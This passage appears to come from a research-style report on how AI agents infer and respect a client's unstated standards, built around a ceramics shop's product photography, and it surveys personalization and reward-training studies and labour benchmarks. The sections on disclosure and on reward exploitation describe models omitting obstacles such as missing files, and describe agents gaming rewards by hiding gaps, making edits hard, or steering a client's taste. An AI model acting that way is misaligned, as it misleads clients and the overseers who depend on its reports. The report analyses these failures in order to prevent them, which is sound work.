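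Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why. It judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting in which people shared it. *IDP-Bench* (2026) summarizes the factors to consider: the roles of the sender, recipient and subject, the type of information, and the conditions on passing it on. The larger pottery gave the agency its test results for use in the pottery's own pictures. Using the results for the shop breaks that condition, even if the agent copies no image and names no one.

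Asking the shop owner doesn't solve the problem, because explaining why the agent suggests steam would reveal the secret, and she can't give permission on the other pottery's behalf. The agent can drop the idea, look for the same finding in published research, or have the agency ask the larger pottery. That client may agree in return for a lower price or access to other clients' results. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a study of how people react to what models infer about them, recommends separate approval for each recipient and purpose instead of a single opt-out. An agency could include the same kind of approval in its contracts.

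Photographers take what they learn from one job to the next, and clients don't expect them to forget how to light a glossy glaze. An agent can likewise reuse general skills, but not facts that a particular client paid for or kept secret. If it can't trace where it learned a specific claim about sales or future products, it should treat the claim as confidential.

Relying on the model's judgment here is risky. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that a model fine-tuned for helpfulness may share stored details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. It is safer to have other software decide, before the model starts work, which client's files it may read. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes such a boundary, which doesn't depend on the choice of model. But controlling file access comes too late if the agency has already fine-tuned one model on both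 clients' work.

### Conflicts within the client's own interest

Sometimes a standard mainly hurts the client herself. The owner dislikes hands in product photographs, but hands show buyers how big a mug is. An agent that simply defers to her treats the job like the portrait, which only had to satisfy the father who ordered it. But she also needs to sell mugs, and a good photographer would tell her if her taste was hurting sales.

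A sales test might seem to settle the question, but small shops seldom have enough visitors. Suppose 3% of visitors buy when the pictures have no hands and 3.6% buy when they do, which would raise sales by a fifth. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.03(0.97)+0.036(0.964)\big]}{(0.036-0.03)^2} \approx 13{,}900$$

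visitors. With 500 visitors a month in total, the test would take more than four years. The agent's advice would therefore have to rest on what works for other shops, and it should tell her so.

The agent should give its advice once, with the reason, and suggest a compromise, such as placing a spoon beside the mug to show its size. It should then follow the client's decision, since she bears the loss. It can raise the matter again if something changes, for example if customers complain that the mugs are smaller than they expected.

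The person who gives feedback may also have different interests from the organisation that pays. Suppose the shop's marketing manager keeps choosing dark, dramatic pictures that would look good in her portfolio but hide the glaze. The agent can't know her motives, and the owner may have asked her for a new look. The agent can tell her that the pictures don't follow the shop's recorded standard, explain why the glaze may matter to buyers, and ask whether the owner has agreed to the change. If the manager has authority over the shop's look, her answer is enough.

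Going straight to the owner would undermine the manager she chose to trust. It makes sense only in serious cases, such as when the manager still insists on misleading pictures after the agent has objected.

### Remembered preferences in the wrong place

The owner may like jokes in her captions, but she won't want them in a notice recalling a batch of cracked mugs.

Yoon and colleagues gave models the stored preferences of ten invented users, such as a humorous tone or the nickname "Rambo", and had them write messages to people such as loan officers and tax agents. Annotators had decided in advance which preferences suited each message. The table shows the results for four models, with and without an instruction to use only the preferences that suited the task.

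| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the instruction | Suitable preferences applied | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

The one-paragraph instruction helped a lot but didn't solve the problem. Letting models reason first increased both the right and the wrong uses.

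Models often apply preferences that they can identify as unsuitable. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) reports tests on the same data. When asked only to decide which preferences applied, Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones. But when it wrote the message, another model rated the presence of those preferences at 9.44 out of 10. The rating fell to 1.83 when Gemma was asked to state its decisions before writing, though it also dropped more of the preferences it should have used. The same approach barely helped the smallest model, whose rating fell from 9.33 to 8.62.

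To find the cause, the researchers measured how strongly a model leaned towards applying a preference:

$$s = \log p(\text{Apply}) - \log p(\text{Suppress})$$

Merely telling a model that it would have to write an answer afterwards raised this score, but its ability to tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones stayed largely intact. Subtracting a fixed amount from the score reduced the unwanted preferences in the answers.

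An agency that rents a model usually can't adjust such scores. It could instead ask the model which standards apply, in a separate request that doesn't mention making pictures, and then include only those standards in the request for the pictures. Jang and colleagues didn't test this remedy for writing messages, but it follows from their finding that models judge well when judging is their only task.

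### Agreeing too readily

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. An agent's record of a client can encourage this by mixing her preferences with her opinions. "The client dislikes hands" is a fact about her taste, but "hands put buyers off" is a claim about buyers and may be false. An agent that stores both as standards may later repeat her opinion to her as professional advice.

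*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on neutral questions after giving them a user's stored beliefs. The median model failed on 97% of the questions, and GPT-5.2, the best, failed on 59%. These figures overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers searched for questions that provoked the fault and counted a failure if any of three answers showed it. Still, switching the memories off reduced failures substantially. Claims of expertise were among the triggers, so a note that the owner has sold pottery for twenty years could make an agent less willing to disagree with her.

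Showing the model fewer memories isn't a good solution. When the researchers supplied only memories that closely resembled the question, the failure rate for sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%, but the failure rate on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. Instructing the model to sort memories by relevance and never treat the user's opinions as facts was a more balanced approach. The agent could also keep the owner's opinions about buyers in a separate part of its record.

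*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without memory on 1,700 questions. Adding memory lowered scores by 26 to 61%. Part of this drop was inevitable, because an agent without memory can't bring up irrelevant memories. A more informative result is GPT-4o mini's score for resisting false statements, which fell from 81 to between 38 and 44 when it had a memory system. That model is now old, but elaborate systems that summarised users' personalities generally did worse than simple retrieval, which is a reason to keep a client's record plain. The test also penalises repetition, which is a fault in conversation but often what a client wants from monthly product photographs.

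### Disclosing assumptions and obstacles

A client who receives forty finished pictures can't see all the guesses behind them. She will notice an unwanted hand, but other mistakes don't show. Suppose the photograph of a new blue mug is missing from the order, so the agent bases its picture on last year's mug, which has a different handle. The picture looks fine, so if the agent doesn't mention the missing photograph, a buyer may be the first to discover the mistake.

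Even the newest models don't reliably disclose problems with their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that they performed about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. So a client can't assume that a more capable model will give a fuller account of its work. OpenAI also found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. An agency could likewise require its agent to list missing files and unconfirmed guesses with every delivery.

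Disclosure also saves the client time. Comparing forty pictures with forty products would take the owner forty minutes at a minute each, but if the agent tells her which picture is doubtful, she can check that one in a minute.

When an agent tells the client which standards it inferred, it should leave out routine choices and give its evidence for the rest. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, people who could see the chats behind an inference used them to check whether the model had misread something or made it up, and then to decide what to correct. For example, the agent could write "I left out hands because you cropped one in March", which the client can check, rather than "I followed your preferences".

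Telling the owner is not enough, however, because even if she replies that the old handle is close enough, the picture will still mislead anyone who buys the mug. The agent should ask her for a photograph of the new handle and deliver the other thirty-nine images in the meantime.

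## Training an agent to ask and infer well

An agency can put much of the advice about asking and inferring into its agent's instructions, but the results are uneven. In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) told two small language models to help users discover what they wanted. One generally improved, but the other got worse because it mostly asked clarifying questions that its simulated users couldn't answer.

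Developers can also train the model to ask and infer well. One shop produces far too little feedback for that, so the training has to draw on many clients, real or simulated. The model learns what carries over between clients, such as when to ask and how to use a record, while details like the warm grey stay in the shop owner's record.

### Why ordinary training favours guessing

Developers usually train a model on human judgments in two stages. First, people compare two replies to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Then the language model generates replies, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce the kind that the reward model scores highly. Kim and colleagues point out that this rewards complete replies to a single message, as if the message contained every important detail.

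Suppose a client asks for a picture of an apron and is equally likely to want it worn or laid flat. Raters give 10 points to a picture of the version the client had in mind, 4 to a picture of the other version, and 3 to a question, because it contains no picture. A guess earns 7 points on average, so training on these ratings teaches the model to guess. If raters instead scored the whole exchange after the client had answered and the model had made the right picture, they might give it 9.

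*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) applies this idea to question answering. It reports that models trained on judgments of two turns did better than those trained on judgments of single replies, and that they could learn when a question was worth asking.

### Pooled and client-specific reward models

Ordinary training also mixes the judgments of people who want different things. Suppose 60% of clients prefer look A and 40% prefer look B. A reward model normally turns its scores into a probability as follows:

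$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, and the best fit to the pooled choices is $r_A - r_B = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. This correctly reflects the 60% of the population who prefer A, but without information about who the client is, the model scores A higher for everyone. An agent trained to get the highest score therefore delivers A every time, which is wrong for 40% of clients, and more data from the same population won't fix this.

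A few of the client's past choices can. Suppose each client picks their preferred look 80% of the time in earlier pairs, with independent errors. Bayes' rule then gives the share of clients for whom the agent's best guess is right:

| Past choices the agent can see | Right for |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| One | 80% |
| Three | 90% |
| Five | 94% |

The calculation assumes that the earlier pairs tested the same preference. Five choices between backgrounds would reveal little about hands.

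Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, trained a model to make this kind of inference. FSPO stands for few-shot preference optimisation, where "few-shot" means that the model sees only a few examples. If $\ell_\theta$ is the usual penalty for ranking a pair of replies wrongly, the method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\ell_\theta(x, y_w, y_l \mid H_u)\big]$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the replies that user $u$ preferred and rejected, and $H_u$ is a handful of that user's other choices. Pooled training leaves out $H_u$. Because the model practises on many users, it learns how to interpret the choices of someone new.

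The researchers used language models to create over a million preferences. In the largest test, 1,500 invented people asked general questions, and an AI judge compared each method's answers with those of the original model, the small Llama 3.2 3B.

| Method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Original model with the user's choices in its prompt | 63.2% |
| Ordinary preference training | 72.4% |
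| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, describing the user before answering | 90.3% |
| Original model with the user's true description | 90.9% |

In a separate test on film and book reviews, FSPO won 78.4% of comparisons when given four of a person's past choices and 80.4% when given eight, so the first few choices helped most. With the description step, which resembles writing a client record, FSPO did almost as well as when it was given the person's true description.

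Fifty real people then compared answers to 11 questions and preferred FSPO's to the original model's 68.2% of the time. That is good evidence that the training helped, but weaker evidence that it personalised the answers, because ordinary training had also beaten the original model in simulation, and the human study didn't test FSPO with somebody else's choices in the prompt.

A model can also appear to use a client's history without learning what she preferred. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained small reward models to read a user's past choices. During training, the histories raised accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%. The researchers then swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected", so that each history described someone with the opposite taste, yet about 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models had probably learned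 shortcuts, such as recognising users by the subjects they asked about.

The researchers' own method, P-TTT, changes a small part of the model's weights for each past pair:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\,\mathbf{v}\,(\mathbf{k}^+ - \mathbf{k}^-)^{\top}$$

The vectors $\mathbf{k}^+$ and $\mathbf{k}^-$ describe the chosen and rejected replies, $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction linked to higher scores, and $\eta$ sets the step size. After this step, new replies that resemble the chosen one score higher. Swapping the labels reverses the change in the weights, and doing so altered 78% of predictions. On simulated users with opposed standards, a pooled model was right 49.9% of the time, a model with the history in its prompt 53.3%, and P-TTT 75.4%.

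These models had at most about a billion parameters, and much larger ones may use a history better. An agency can easily check whether its agent uses the owner's verdicts by swapping "approved" and "rejected" in a copy of the shop's record. If the agent still ranks new drafts in the same order, it isn't using them.

With real people, a personal model can be no more accurate than one shared by everyone. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) gave each user $u$ the weights $w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$, where $\bar{w}$ is common to all users and $\delta_u$ is that user's departure from it. It fitted the weights to people's judgments of chatbot replies, including 200 users with a median of 225 comparisons each. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero, which leaves a pooled model, changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage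 point. Fitting $\delta_u$ for a new user from five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse.

The method did work when the researchers gave simulated users opposing tastes. Each user's own model was then right 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a single shared model. So the real users either differed little in ways that lasted from one reply to the next, or differed in ways the method couldn't detect. Results for images are slightly more encouraging. On pairs where people disagreed, Maerten and colleagues correctly predicted the choices of people in their training data 61% of the time, compared with 55% for new people. But people in that study had rated 365 images on average. An agency should therefore use a client-specific model only if it predicts that client's later choices better than a shared model does.

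### Rewarding a question for what follows

*STaR-GATE* (2024) trained a model on its own questions to make it better at asking. This "questioner" interviewed a second model that played a person with a hidden profile. A third model could see the profile and wrote an ideal answer to the person's request. *STaR-GATE* trained the questioner on the questions that made it most likely to give this ideal answer, then repeated the process. It used 25,500 combinations of person and task. After two rounds, the questioner's answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. The reward measured whether a question was informative but included no penalty for taking up the person's time.

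*CollabLLM* (2025) extended the idea from questions to every kind of reply. Before scoring a reply, the system simulates how the conversation might continue:

$$\text{reward}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t^f_j \mid g)\big]$$

Here $m_j$ is the reply at turn $j$, $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation through that reply, $t^f_j$ is a simulated continuation, and $R^*$ scores the whole conversation against the user's goal $g$. A question about the aprons would earn a high score if most continuations led quickly to the right picture. The training covered document editing, coding and mathematics. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%.

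### Charging for questions

Rewarding an agent for asking questions can make it ask too many. UserRL, described in the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), provides standard environments where agents practice with simulated users on tasks such as clarifying a request or planning a trip. But Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, object that such work mostly ignores the effort users spend answering. They built the UserVille environment, where an agent loses points for some questions.

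The environment rewrites a precise software request as a vague one. A simulated user keeps the precise version and has a preference about the conversation itself, such as wanting all the questions at the start. The agent's reward has three parts:

- It earns points for completing the task.
- It gains 0.05 if every question is easy, meaning that the precise request contains the answer. It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to do extra work.
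- It gains another 0.05 for fully respecting the user's preference about the conversation and loses points for violating it.

The table shows how different rewards affected a 36-billion-parameter model whose task was to find the code that needed changing. All scores are out of 100. The middle column gives the share of sessions that demanded little of the user. If the model gave a wrong answer without asking anything, the session counts as demanding a lot.

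| Training reward | Task | Low user effort | User's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task and preference | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| All three parts | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Without the penalty, the agent increasingly asked questions that users couldn't answer or had to research. With it, the agent learned to ask questions in every vague task but seldom in precise ones. The average of the three scores across this task and a web research task rose from 45.3 to 62.0.

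In a study with 33 programmers, the trained agent's overall rating was 3.75, compared with 3.45 before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. Participants thought it asked roughly the right number of questions in 79% of sessions. But it also asked more high-effort questions than the other models, and some participants complained of excessive or generic questions. One likely reason is that training didn't penalize easy questions, however many the agent asked. Even an easy question interrupts a shop owner at a craft fair, so her agent's training should penalize every message.

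Other training methods evaluate the questions more directly. *SpeakRL* (2025) describes a judge model that rewards well-formulated questions, and *IntentRL* (2026) describes a simulated user that flags repeated or irrelevant ones. However, a judge model can't measure how much a particular client minds being asked.

### DiscoverLLM and intentions not yet formed

All these schemes assume that the user has an answer to give. Kim and colleagues instead simulate users who discover what they want as they go. Each simulated user has a tree of intentions that runs from general to specific. For a poem, "includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet" and then "includes a cat".

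At the start, the user knows only some general intentions and can't mention the rest. The agent's reply reveals the next intention if it asks about that intention by name or shows a draft that satisfies it. Asking "What type of pet?" doesn't work, because the user hasn't thought of a cat yet. Drafts that are related to an intention but don't satisfy it can also reveal it after a few attempts, as when the shop owner discovered that she disliked hands by seeing one.

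If $I_t$ is the set of intentions the user has discovered before reply $t$, that reply earns

$$R_t = |I_{t+1}| - |I_t| - \min\big(\lambda\max(0, n_t-\tau),\,1\big)$$

where $n_t$ is the reply's length, $\tau$ is the length allowed without a penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for extra length. Each discovery is worth one point and the penalty is never more than one, so a long reply that reveals something doesn't lose points overall.

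To build the trees, the researchers had a language model list the features of finished stories, articles and drawings, then make those features gradually vaguer. They used 500 works of each kind to train two models with about 8 billion parameters. Evaluation conversations lasted five turns. The table compares their best discovery score in each setting with the best alternative's. A higher score means that the user discovered more of the intentions that separated the models.

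| Work | Llama, alternative | Llama, DiscoverLLM | Qwen, alternative | Qwen, DiscoverLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 38.2 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Technical writing | 49.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Drawings | 45.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 48.9 |

CollabLLM scored below the untrained Llama model on all three kinds of work because it tended to ask questions that these users couldn't answer. The simulation's rules ensure that such questions fail, so the result is better read as a comparison of two ideas about clients than as a judgment of CollabLLM. A Llama version trained only on creative writing also outperformed the alternatives on five unfamiliar tasks, including prompts for image generators, scoring 54.6 compared with 48.8 for the best alternative.

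After training, the best Qwen model alternated between offering options and developing one of them. Before training, 91% of its three-turn sequences consisted only of single drafts. When trained only to imitate successful conversations, it often kept offering options after the user was ready to settle on one.

Seventy-five people then wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three models. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction 8 out of 10 or higher, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original model with instructions. With about 25 people per group, the first two figures differ by one person. DiscoverLLM's users also tended to finish faster, but some found its options overwhelming or too similar.

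For the ceramics shop, the method would teach an agent to show contrasting aprons when the owner is vague, then refine the one she picks. It would not teach the agent to avoid implanting preferences, because the simulated user can discover only intentions that are already in the tree, and a persuasive draft can't add new ones. The simulated user also never changes its mind. Only 4 of the 75 human conversations contained a real reversal, but each conversation lasted a single session, and a shop owner may order for years, which gives her more time to change her mind.

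### A reward for a year of orders

The methods from STaR-GATE to DiscoverLLM score one task or conversation. For a client who orders every month, the reward should cover the whole series:

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(A_t - E_t - Q_t)$$

For order $t$, $A_t$ is the value to the client of the work she finally accepts, $E_t$ is the cost of edits, measured by the owner's time, and $Q_t$ is the cost of answering questions, all in dollars.

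Suppose an accepted order is worth 300 dollars. If the agent uses white backgrounds, the owner spends 6 dollars' worth of time making their color warmer. Asking the owner about backgrounds would cost 10 dollars, but the agent wouldn't need to ask again.

| Agent's choice | One order | Twelve orders |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 294 | 3,528 |
| Ask once and remember | 290 | 3,590 |

An agent rewarded for each order separately would learn not to ask questions. Rewarding it for the total over a year of orders favours asking, but only if the agent can keep notes between orders during training. It then also learns to write useful notes, since a note such as "warm grey, product shots" saves edits in later months.

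It is hard to tell from a yearly total which decisions earned the points. One remedy is to run the same simulated year several times from March onwards, with and without the question, and compare the totals. Sun and colleagues make a similar comparison within single tasks, scoring each of eight attempts against the average of all eight.

### How an agent could exploit the reward

Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour the client would hate, even if the agent never plans to cheat. Bland work is the simplest example. Suppose an accepted picture scores 1 point, minus 0.5 if it needs an edit. A dull picture of a mug on grey is always accepted unedited, so it scores 1. A livelier one, which the owner would like better, averages only 0.85 because it has a 30% chance of needing an edit, so the agent learns to make dull pictures.

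The problem is that every accepted picture gets the same score. The agency could give an extra point to a picture that the owner chooses for her home page. If the livelier picture has a 30% chance of being chosen, its average score rises to 1.15. The agency could also occasionally ask the owner to choose between the agent's picture and a deliberately plain one.

Each term invites other tricks:

| Term | What could raise the score | Possible remedy |
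|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Delivering when the owner approves in bulk, or hiding a missing product photograph | Count only pictures she opened, and subtract later complaints and returns |
| Edit cost | Merging the layers so that editing is too much trouble | Compare deliveries with what she publishes |
| Cost of questions | Replacing questions with long notes or endless samples | Charge for her time, whatever form the request takes |

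Adding up rewards across orders creates two further problems. If the penalties for a demanding client's edits and questions exceed the reward for the work she accepts, the agent scores higher when she leaves, because lost months count as zero. The reward should therefore include a penalty for losing her. The agent also scores higher if it can persuade the client to adopt a taste that is easy to satisfy. For example, by presenting plain front views as the professional choice in January, it could avoid edits until December. Checking her choices among contrasting pictures, some from other sources, would make such steering easier to notice.

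There is evidence that optimisation can damage qualities that the reward leaves out. When Sun and colleagues removed the reward for respecting users' preferences, compliance with one required answer format fell from nearly 100% to about 30% during training. Reward models for images have a similar weakness. Maerten and colleagues repeatedly rewrote prompts to raise the scores given by two pooled reward models, and the pictures became oversaturated, with a generic "AI look". People ranked them below pictures from the original prompts, with Elo scores of 959 and 922 against 1016. An agency that trains against a reward model should therefore keep checking the results with people.

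### Simulated clients and real ones

Training an agent on a year of orders from real owners would take too long, so developers have to simulate the owners. The most direct comparison of simulated and real users is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which 451 people and 31 simulators dealt with the same customer service agent on 165 airline and shopping tasks. The people were playing assigned customers, so even they may have been more patient than someone whose flight had really been cancelled.

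The simulators were too helpful. With GPT-4o as the customer, 1% of messages were short, compared with 29% for people, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% for people. Simulators tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

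Simulated users also rated the agent as more pleasant to deal with than people did, though the one that the researchers examined closely was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. The automatic check could not replace these ratings, since people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures.

Customer service differs from creative work, but *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), from Microsoft Research, also reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks.

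An agent that makes product images can learn to ask too often or too rarely if it trains with an unrealistic simulated client. If the simulated client corrects every mistake, a wrong guess does little harm, so the agent learns not to ask. With a real client who seldom comments, the same mistake can recur for months, so the agent should ask.

A simulated owner who always describes her wishes correctly has the opposite effect, because the agent learns to ask even about things that a real owner describes badly, such as the shade of grey she wants. These errors won't reliably cancel out, because one concerns how often clients comment and the other how accurately they answer.

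Better instructions for the simulator may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect their findings, its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6, although some behaviours improved. Combining simulators with different habits looks more promising, since the Microsoft researchers found that it brought the mix of behaviour closer to that of real users. An agency could use its own logs to set how often simulated owners ignore a message, approve a batch without looking at it or fix a picture themselves.

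The simulated owners' tastes need similar care. Singh and colleagues found that their training data had to be both varied and consistent, so they added details to each invented person until that person's choices stopped conflicting. Real clients are less consistent, and an agent trained only on perfectly consistent ones may infer too much from a single click. So a simulated shop owner could firmly dislike hands in pictures but still approve a picture with one in it on a busy day.

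## Measuring whether an agent has learned a client's standards

An agent can do well with simulated clients in training and still disappoint the owner of the ceramics shop. The most obvious check is to measure what share of its finished work clients would accept.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects, including logos, floor plans, animations and 3D models. Most came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200.

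The agent receives the brief and the files and makes its own version. Three people then compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether the agent's version is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's score, called its automation rate, is the share of projects that pass.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Better test conditions probably account for some of the rise. In the original tests, agents that operated a desktop computer normally had an hour per project, while those tested in July had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications.

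Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Nearly all the work failed, though, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two people who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. More reassuringly, the researchers rechecked every pass and a random sample of 50 projects, and found no work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected.

The evaluators were told to judge as a reasonable client would and to set aside their own preferences. Posner applied much the same standard to the factory walls in Indiana. This standard makes the scores easier to reproduce, but it deliberately leaves out taste, so an agent that put a hand in every mug photograph could pass every time, even if the client disliked hands.

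The researchers also sorted the faults in about 400 evaluations into four categories, and one piece of work could have faults in several categories. They didn't separate stated from unstated standards, so the last column of the table is an interpretation based on their examples.

| Fault | Share of work | Example | Unstated standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes | Often, a trade standard |
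| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes | Seldom, since the brief usually says what to deliver |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file | Technically, but every agent should know it |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changes from one view to the next | Often, a trade standard |

These percentages describe the agents of 2025, and newer ones probably deliver fewer empty files. Even when work is marked as poor quality, the score doesn't show whether the agent was unaware of a standard or unable to meet it. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. The Center for AI Safety considered Fable 5's ring much better than earlier attempts but still unprofessional, because the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. A note would help if Fable 5 didn't know that prongs matter, but if it knew and couldn't model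 them, it needs better tools or more skill. To investigate, a tester could show the agent its ring beside the professional's and ask what a jeweller would object to.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring each project against a detailed checklist, but gave this up because some work, particularly design, could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. So even people who had the brief and a finished example struggled to write down everything that mattered.

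### One order and no client

The index can't show whether an agent learns from a client, because it contains only one-off orders. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires contact with the client, and their instructions to the agents include "Do not ask any questions." An agent has to guess even when it would be sensible to ask, as with the aprons. It also has no earlier orders to study and no later order in which to apply a correction.

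The briefs are probably clearer than usual too. The freelancers who had done the jobs supplied the briefs, and the researchers asked them for clarifications or missing files when necessary. The briefs may therefore include some of what the freelancers originally learned in conversation with their clients.

Brand and Burnham (2026) make a broader version of this criticism in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. They reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two tests of office work, GDPval and APEX-Agents, for the research group Epoch AI. In all three, an agent gets one fixed prompt and delivers once, while people at work often go back and forth to settle goals and give feedback. The tasks are also separate from a company's general policies and ways of working. Brand and Burnham expect agents with higher scores to be more useful in practice, but mainly for isolated tasks that somebody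 else has defined.

They add that the lack of context is fairly realistic for freelance work. That is true of a new client's first order, but the ceramics shop has two years of approved images, and a good agent should learn more from them than a newcomer could from the brief.

Epoch AI has since tested models on its own work, which comes closer to testing house standards. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements that the organisation sets for its employees. For one task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and had to design a new one. It produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. This is only one graphic, and clutter breaks a trade standard as well as a house style. Still, the model didn't learn from the examples to keep its chart simple. *How good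 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that newer models also fall short, with none of six models meeting the employee standard.

Hong and colleagues stress that work that meets 65% of the requirements still fails, because somebody has to find and fix the rest. But they removed a task that asked for a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

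### Automated judges

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to act as an automated judge. It opened and inspected the professional's files and the AI-made ones in real applications, then decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The developers adjusted its strictness until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, in line with the 3.3% that human evaluators had passed. They then tried it on two newer models.

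| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

If both figures cover all 240 projects, people passed 15 of GPT-5.5's projects and the judge passed about 43. Even if the judge's 43 included all 15 that people passed, the other 28, or 65%, were wrongly approved. For Opus 4.8, at least 25 of the judge's 45 approvals were wrong.

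The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the difficulty of inspecting the work, which requires the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes to catch this.

Part of the cause may be that the developers set the judge's strictness using work from models that nearly always failed, often obviously. Better models' mistakes are harder to spot, so a setting that was strict enough for older models' work becomes too lenient. An agency that uses an automated judge should therefore have people recheck a random sample of the judge's approvals after every change of model.

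The judge did rank the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such judges are useful for following relative progress, but the evidence is thin. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the four earlier models scored between 2.5% and 4.17%, a difference of four projects, and Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by five. Luck could easily have changed the order within either group, so the judge's main success was placing the two new models above the four old ones.

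Comparing models is also different from deciding whether to send forty pictures to the shop owner. An agency choosing between two agents can use a lenient judge if it is equally lenient to both. But if the judge approves a picture of a bluish bowl, the owner or her customers have to find the mistake. One judge with fixed standards also can't represent every client, since professionals often disagreed about looks in the Human Creativity Benchmark.

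### A worker and a critic

An automated judge can still be useful before delivery. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, so it paired each one with a separate critic:

1. The worker makes the files the brief asks for.
2. The critic, which had no part in making them, opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief as a demanding client would.
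3. The worker revises the files, and the critic looks again.
4. The loop ends when the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. The limit was normally 50 dollars per project, and 150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

The developers say the loop improved results, but they also changed the software and time limits and don't report how much of the improvement came from the critic. A critic that passes bad work does less harm in this loop than a lenient judge does in a test, because each fault the critic finds still leads to a better picture.

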